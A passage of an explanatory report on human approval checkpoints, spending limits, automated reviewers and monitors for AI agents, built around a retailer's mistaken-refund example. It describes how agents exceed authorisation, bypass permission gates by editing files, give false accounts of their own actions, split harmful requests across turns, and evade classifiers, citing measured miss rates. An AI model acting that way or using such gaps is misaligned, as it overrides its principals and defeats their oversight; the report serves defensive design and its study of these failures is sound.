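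AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning in the request, which can help a reviewer understand a strange proposal. But an agent's account of its own actions can be false, as it was in the Singapore and Korea test, so the retailer should show the recorded facts first and clearly label the agent's explanation.

Reading a request like this takes longer than clicking "allow". At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 requests a day would take about nine hours of staff time, and reviewing 100 would take just under an hour.

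### The approver, and the wait

Each request should go to a named person who can open both customer records, knows the refund policy and can refuse without getting into trouble. If a manager judges a support worker by the number of tickets she closes, she has a reason to approve. The system should record who decided, what she saw and when, as AWS advises.

She also needs an option between yes and no. She may not know whether Ruth and Emma are the same person, but she can hold the ticket and ask the customer. Some products already let reviewers attach comments or changes to their decision, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

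The approval should cover only the actions she saw. If the agent changes the refund from $80 to $90, the system has to get her approval again. It should accept each approval only once, so an agent that retries can't use it for a second refund. The approval should also expire, perhaps at the end of the day. Just before the actions run, a program should check that neither customer record has changed since she looked.

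AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations, but says each should cover a specific command or resource and somebody must be able to revoke it. The retailer could let the email agent send one fixed confirmation message without asking. It shouldn't give standing approval for every email, because then no person would judge whether any of them should be sent.

If nobody answers a request in time, it should go to a second reviewer, and if that reviewer doesn't answer either, the system should normally refuse it. But refusing can sometimes be the riskier choice. If an agent wants to freeze an account because it suspects a thief is using it, waiting until Monday may cause more harm than freezing it by mistake. The retailer should therefore choose the default for each type of action by considering what happens if nobody acts.

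The agents also need to wait at a point where nothing is half done, such as just before step 9. If they stopped between the refund and the email, the customer might see the money and write again, and another copy of the records agent could pick up her new ticket. The system should hold all tickets about the same charge until the reviewer decides. If the reviewer refuses, the agent should hand the ticket to a person and end its run so that it doesn't look for another way to close the ticket.

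### Approving a whole plan

With plan approval, a person approves a set of actions in advance and the agent carries them out without asking about each one. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission prompts, which suggests that they think harder about plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that Devin, a coding agent, asks once about its plan and again about the finished code.

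*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a strict version for an automated laboratory. Before the agent can use an instrument, a program checks that the instrument can run the method, and then a scientist sees a card listing the samples the agent may touch, the goal of the experiment, the method and the maximum number of injections. If the scientist approves, the agent can work without asking again, but a program compares everything the agent submits with the approved limits. If the scientist refuses, the plan remains a draft and nothing reaches the instrument.

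This works because the limits are precise enough for a program to enforce. A plan that says "sort out the customer's duplicate account" would permit almost anything. The retailer's plan should name the records, the amount, the recipient and the facts it relies on. The system should then stop and ask again in any of these cases:

- The agent wants to use a record, recipient or tool that the plan doesn't name.
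- The cost or the number of actions would exceed the plan's limit.
- A fact that the plan relies on turns out to be false, such as both charges having the same order number.
- Somebody has changed one of the records since the approval.
- The agent needs new access.
- The approval has expired.

A program can check all of these, but it can detect a false assumption only if the plan states it. Plans also leave out details that may matter. In the invoice scenario, the contents of the auditor's report changed while the plan to send it stayed the same. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* therefore combines a preview of the plan with confirmation of any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. For the retailer, that would mean approving the text of an unusual email as well as the plan to send it.

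Checking a plan also helps because early mistakes can waste a lot of time. When the agent's error came early in the task, the intermediate checks that Zhou and colleagues tested cut the total time by about 29%. The checks made almost no difference for errors in the middle and added 4.5% for late ones. The researchers' method places checks to save time, based on the agent's error rate and how long it takes to check, find a mistake and redo the work. It therefore wouldn't necessarily stop before a quick but disastrous deletion, so they suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

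Developers already do some of this informally. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with their agents, watched the agents work and reviewed the results.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose a supervisor approves a plan for the ticket agent, which then asks the records agent to carry it out. The refund tool should look up the supervisor's approval itself, just as it should when a customer claims to have a manager's approval, and check that the approval covers this agent, this order and this amount.

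An action should be approved by the person with authority over whatever it will change, no matter which agent proposed it. A support supervisor can approve an $80 refund, but if the records agent requests administrator access to the database, the request should go to whoever runs the database. The ticket agent can't approve either request on their behalf. If the records agent starts a helper, the helper should get no more authority than the approval gave the records agent, and should lose that authority when the approval expires.

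One approval is enough for a refund handled by a chain of three agents if the reviewer sees the original ticket, the summary and the final action together. She can then spot where an agent dropped the customer's hedge, such as "seems to".

Placing checkpoints gets harder when the agents belong to different organisations or meet on the open internet, as in the wider cases that Reid and colleagues cover in their 2026 report. The retailer can only place checkpoints inside agents it governs. If a customer's own AI agent writes the ticket, the retailer can't control how that agent gets her consent, but it can still place a checkpoint before its own refund tool pays out.

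The report distinguishes controls an organisation can apply alone from those that need shared rules or public infrastructure, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the Australian government to anything. For approvals, the retailer should keep its checkpoints on the tools and data it controls and treat another organisation's claim of human approval as unverified.

### People stepping in with real customers

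*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of human intervention that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran in August 2024. It covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats with real customers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent on simple, standard requests while handling the other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat without the agent.

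For the simple requests, chats in the supervised group were 17% shorter, and customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem. But the average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

People took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent began, either because a monitoring program prompted them to or on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled alone.

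| Why a person took over | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The program detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker decided to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

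Workers could apparently rescue a chat when the only problem was that the agent had reached the limit of its ability. They did much worse once the customer was frustrated, and they wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in those chats. Wang and colleagues think that workers put in less effort because the chats seemed beyond saving, and that stepping in earlier would help.

The randomisation supports the overall results but not the comparisons between rows. The researchers matched each chat with one from the other group on 12 characteristics, but the matched customers hadn't necessarily become frustrated. The second row therefore probably exaggerates how badly those takeovers went. Workers who stepped in on their own may also have picked chats they thought they could save.

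These workers took over conversations that were already going wrong, whereas a checkpoint makes the agent wait before it acts, so the experiment can't show how many wrong refunds an approval step would prevent. It does support asking a person at the first sign of doubt. For the retailer, that sign is the customer's "seems to", which appears before any money moves, rather than her daughter's complaint after the account has disappeared.

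The retailer's approvers should keep handling some tickets themselves, even though that leaves them less time for approval requests. People who only supervise may lose skill over time, a concern that Wang and colleagues share. In the experiment, ratings for the chats that supervisors handled entirely themselves rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the agent left them more time for those customers.

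## What would such checkpoints miss, and what else can catch it?

A checkpoint before the refund works only if the system recognises the risky step, the reviewer understands what that step will do, and the agent can't act without her approval. Any of these conditions can fail. Other controls can catch some of what the checkpoint misses, but they have gaps too.

### Twelve refunds of $80

Suppose the retailer lets the records agent refund broken goods without approval, up to $100 at a time. A café claims that twelve $80 kettles arrived broken. A single $960 refund would need a person's approval, but the agent might refund each kettle separately, perhaps only because the order lists them on twelve lines. Each refund would look routine. If the claim is false, the company loses $960 without anyone having approved the total.

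A running total would catch this. Before each payment, the refund tool adds up what the customer has received in the past 30 days and stops for approval if the new refund would take the total above $200. The first two refunds go through. The third would bring the total to $240, so the tool stops with $160 paid, and the reviewer can consider the remaining $800 as one claim.

The result depends on what the total counts. In the second case below, the refunds are spread over twelve customer accounts but all go to one bank card.

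| Limit | Twelve refunds to one customer | Twelve accounts, one card |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | Pays $960 | Pays $960 |
| $200 per customer in 30 days | Stops after $160 | Pays $960 |
| $200 per card in 30 days | Stops after $160 | Stops after $160 |

The refund tool has to keep the total itself, because each copy of the records agent has data only on its own refunds. The tool also has to check the total and record the new refund in one operation, or two copies could both issue refunds based on the same out-of-date total.

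Running totals delay some honest customers, such as a café that really received twelve broken kettles. They also work only for harm that someone has thought to count. Money, deleted records and outgoing emails are easy to count. But a customer's address can leak in pieces across several emails that each reveal very little, and none of these totals would show it.

### Evidence spread over several turns

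A checker has to consider the whole run to catch harm of that kind. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDiR, a defence against attacks that split a harmful request into several harmless-looking ones. In its tests on 365 such tasks, three small open models carried out the harmful request in 48% to 66% of the tasks when they had no defence.

Before each action, ReDiR makes an extra pass over the record of the run and compresses it into eight lists of numbers. It feeds these into the model to steer it towards stopping if the pieces of a task add up to something harmful. To train ReDiR, Dai and colleagues showed the model each harmful task stated openly and collected its safe responses. They then trained ReDiR to make the model give the same responses when the task came in pieces, without changing the model itself.

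With ReDiR, the models completed 0% to 7.9% of the harmful tasks. Those tasks include 55 used in training, so the results on unfamiliar tools are more informative. On 295 tasks with tools that ReDiR hadn't been trained on, it reduced harmful completions from 41–63% to 0–6.8%. With MAGE, the strongest competing defence, the models still completed 16% to 34%.

ReDiR was less effective against a different attack, in which the malicious instructions come from a tool's results. For one model, it cut the success rate of these attacks from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE cut it to 1.2% but made the agent worse at ordinary work. ReDiR stopped none of 50 harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

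If the retailer rents its model from another company, it probably couldn't install ReDiR, which needs access to the model's internals. It could still give its own checker the whole history of a ticket instead of only the latest step.

### A risky step on the safe list

The retailer might let agents change a delivery address without asking because staff can change it back, but staff can do that only until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

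Random checks can reveal such mistakes. Suppose agents make 20 wrong address changes a day and staff inspect 1% of the steps that ran without approval. On any given day, staff have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing at least one wrong change. The chance rises to 63% after five days, by which time 100 parcels may have gone to the wrong place.

An automated auditor can check every step, whatever its label. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, AgentForesight-7B, to audit multi-agent runs as they happen. After each step, the model reads the record so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm naming the faulty step and the agent responsible. They trained it on about 2,300 runs. The first stage used pairs of records that differed only in whether they included the decisive error, and the second rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent.

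The main score combines how many errors the auditor traced to the exact step with how many of its alarms were correct. AgentForesight-7B scored 66.4 out of 100, compared with 46.6 for the best rival, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 43.2%. Staff would soon ignore an auditor that interrupted nearly half of all sound runs.

The new auditor still identified the exact step in only 59.5% of the failed runs. It scored above 77 on maths and coding but 48.7 on tasks such as looking things up on the web, which are closer to the retailer's work.

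The auditor also looks for errors that make a task fail, not for harm. If an agent reads fifty confidential records and then answers the customer correctly, the run can still count as safe under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The auditor also judges each step after it has happened. It could catch the ticket agent's misleading summary at step 3, well before any money moves, but it can't prevent a mistaken refund.

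### Estimating the chance of trouble ahead

A monitor can intervene earlier if it predicts whether a run will become unsafe. In *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), experts describe each situation with a few yes-or-no facts and say which situations are unsafe. The system counts how often each situation led to each of the others in past runs and uses these counts to estimate the chance that the current run will stay safe. It intervenes if that chance falls below a set threshold.

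The retailer's facts might include whether there are two customer records, whether anyone has confirmed that they belong to one person, and whether the agent has deleted one. Suppose that in past runs with two unconfirmed records, the agent asked the customer 40% of the time and prepared a deletion 60% of the time. Once it had prepared a deletion, it went ahead in 90% of cases. The chance of avoiding an unconfirmed deletion is then

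0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%.

With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would intervene as soon as the agent found the two records, before the agent proposed deleting anything.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the ProbGuard monitor on simulated cars and household robots. When it prompted the household agents to reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell by 65% and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as they did without the monitor. A stricter version that halted the agents reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks. In the driving tests, the monitor warned up to about 16 seconds in advance at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

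The method works only if experts have described the danger beforehand. It also predicts from the current situation alone, so the café's tenth refund would look the same as its first unless one of the facts it uses is whether total refunds have passed a limit. Rare harms are also hard to predict, because past runs may contain few or no examples. A customer's ticket can raise problems that nobody has listed, whereas a car or a stove has fairly few important conditions.

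### When the reviewer doesn't know enough

A reviewer may read a request carefully and still not know what it means. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24% of harmful requests even with the clearest display. Some facts also don't appear in any display. The database contains the names Ruth Hale and Emma Hale, but it may not show whether Emma is Ruth's daughter or a name Ruth used on an old account.

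Delaying execution can bring in someone who knows whether the action is a mistake. After the reviewer approves closing Emma's account, the system could send a notice to the phone number on each record and wait seven days. If Emma is a real customer, she can object. Her objection would add information that neither the agents nor the reviewer had, and that a second review of the same screen would not provide.

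This works less well if both records have the same phone number, or if Emma ignores the message. It can't protect against disclosure in the same way, because telling the recipient what an email will say reveals the information. For emails, a short delay mainly gives staff time to notice a mistake and cancel.

### Agents that move too fast or go around the checkpoint

A supervisor who relies on alerts may be too slow, as OpenAI was when it took more than five hours to begin stopping its agents. A checkpoint avoids this problem by making the action wait, but mistakes on steps that need no approval can still add up quickly. An agent that issued one $80 refund a second would pay out $288,000 in an hour. A limit of 150 refunds an hour, enforced by the refund tool, would cap the total at $12,000.

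Agents can also bypass a checkpoint unintentionally. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that has replaced many approval prompts. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In the version tested, auto mode let agents read freely and edit files inside the project, because programmers can usually undo such edits. A classifier model decided whether to allow or block most other actions.

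Ji and colleagues gave an agent 128 requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 93 of them (37%) were file edits that the classifier never judged. Of those edits, 51 went beyond what the user had authorised. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, for example, the agent could edit the file that listed the jobs instead. It used another tool that could do the work and wasn't trying to avoid the check.

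The test put these lists inside the project folder, so the problem is probably less common in ordinary programming. But the retailer could easily have the same arrangement. Its refund tool might require approval, while the accounts department pays everything listed in a shared spreadsheet each night. An agent that can edit the spreadsheet can issue a refund without using the tool. The best place for the check is therefore the payment itself, because every refund has to go through it.

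Narrow permissions also help, because an agent that can't edit the spreadsheet can't use it to pay anyone. Written instructions are a weaker substitute. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in the instruction files that Claude Code reads, and estimated that a built-in control matched only 16.6% of them. Even that estimate is too high, since only about a third of the matches agreed with human labels. For example, the built-in controls can't check a rule like "never commit secrets", because they can block a command or a file path but don't inspect what a file contains.

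### How good are automated reviewers?

An automated reviewer can answer in seconds and doesn't tire. Ji and colleagues quote Anthropic's error rates for auto mode as 0.4% of safe actions blocked and 17% of dangerous ones allowed. They describe these as rates on production traffic, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a more specific source for each. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by the company's own employees. The 17% comes from only 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised. That is about nine misses, with a 95% Wilson interval for the rate of about 9% to 30%.

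Auto mode's classifier runs a quick filter that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check on only the flagged actions. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Likewise, the retailer's customer asked for one account but didn't agree to have her daughter's deleted.

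Ji and colleagues found much higher error rates than Anthropic did. Counting file edits, 81% of the unauthorised actions went through. Among the actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. They caution against comparing these rates directly with Anthropic's, because their tasks deliberately placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones. But the retailer faces the same difficulty when two customers share a surname and an email address, so it should probably expect results somewhat closer to theirs.

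Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since an early version was tested. It reports that in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary mistakes, so the improvement may not carry over to vague requests.

A reviewer's inputs matter as much as its model. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. An agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and malicious text on a web page doesn't reach it. But in the refund case, the database returns the two first names as a tool result, so a reviewer built this way would receive them only if the agent repeated them in a call.

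Anthropic also runs the check when one agent delegates work to another. Without it, the second agent's reviewer would treat the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user. The retailer needs a similar check at step 3, when the ticket agent tells the records agent to remove an account.

OpenAI tested its automated reviewer on records from the July break-in at Hugging Face. The reviewer examines tool calls that need extra permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. It wasn't running during the incident, but in preliminary experiments it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, though OpenAI gives no exact detection rate or false alarm rate, and it chose runs it already knew were bad. A flag also helps only if it leads to action, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert.

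### Telling agents to quit

An agent that stops when it is unsure can prevent harm on steps where nobody thought to put a checkpoint. In one of the simulated ToolEmu scenarios that Bonagiri and colleagues used, a user asks an agent to withdraw all his Bitcoin to an address saved in his notes, but the notes contain two addresses. When the agent was allowed to quit but given no advice on when to do so, it noticed the problem and sent the money to the first address anyway. When it was explicitly told to quit if it couldn't rule out harm, it stopped and asked which address he meant.

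Across the study's 12 models, the explicit instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17. The effects varied widely between models.

| Models | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Six proprietary models | +0.64 | −0.10 |
| Six open model setups | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o alone | +0.97 | −0.31 |

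Some models hardly responded to the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly. The scoring also favours quitting, because an agent that stops before making any risky call earns the top safety score. A single model simulated the tools and gave both scores, so its mistakes could affect the whole comparison.

The instruction is easy to add, so the retailer should probably use it, provided the agent hands the ticket to a person when it quits. But the retailer shouldn't rely on the agent to stop when it should, since even the best model in AgentAbstain handled only 59.5% of the paired tasks correctly. If the agent mistakes Emma's account for a duplicate, it won't be in doubt, so the instruction won't stop it.

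### When several layers miss the same thing

Each of these controls can support human approval in a different way.

| Control | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the agent's job | A wrong refund by an agent that is allowed to issue refunds |
| Spending limits and running totals | Many small payments that add up | Harm that nobody counts |
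| Delayed execution | Mistakes that a customer or colleague notices in time | Mistakes that nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Automated review | Dangerous actions too numerous for people to check | Harm that depends on facts the reviewer doesn't receive |

As with copies of one model, several controls protect less than their number suggests if they tend to fail on the same cases.

In an experiment, Anthropic showed testers dangerous commands. It also ran the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%), compared with the testers' 143. The published totals are enough to work out how far the two overlapped.

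| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of 6. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. A careful reviewer could well catch more of the commands that auto mode missed than these testers did, but would probably still do worst on those commands.

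Controls can share other weaknesses. A person and a program will tend to make the same mistake if both read only the ticket agent's summary. Two limits in the same refund tool fail together if the agent can pay through the spreadsheet instead. OpenAI also warns that agents may attack the controls, so a monitor that shares the agents' credentials could fail along with everything it monitors.

The retailer should therefore choose controls that depend on different information and systems. A spending limit at the payment provider still works if the ticket summary is wrong, and a notice to Emma still works if every program has mistaken her for her mother. To measure their combined protection, the retailer could plant 100 wrong refunds and deletions in a test, including some with shared addresses, and count how many get past every control.
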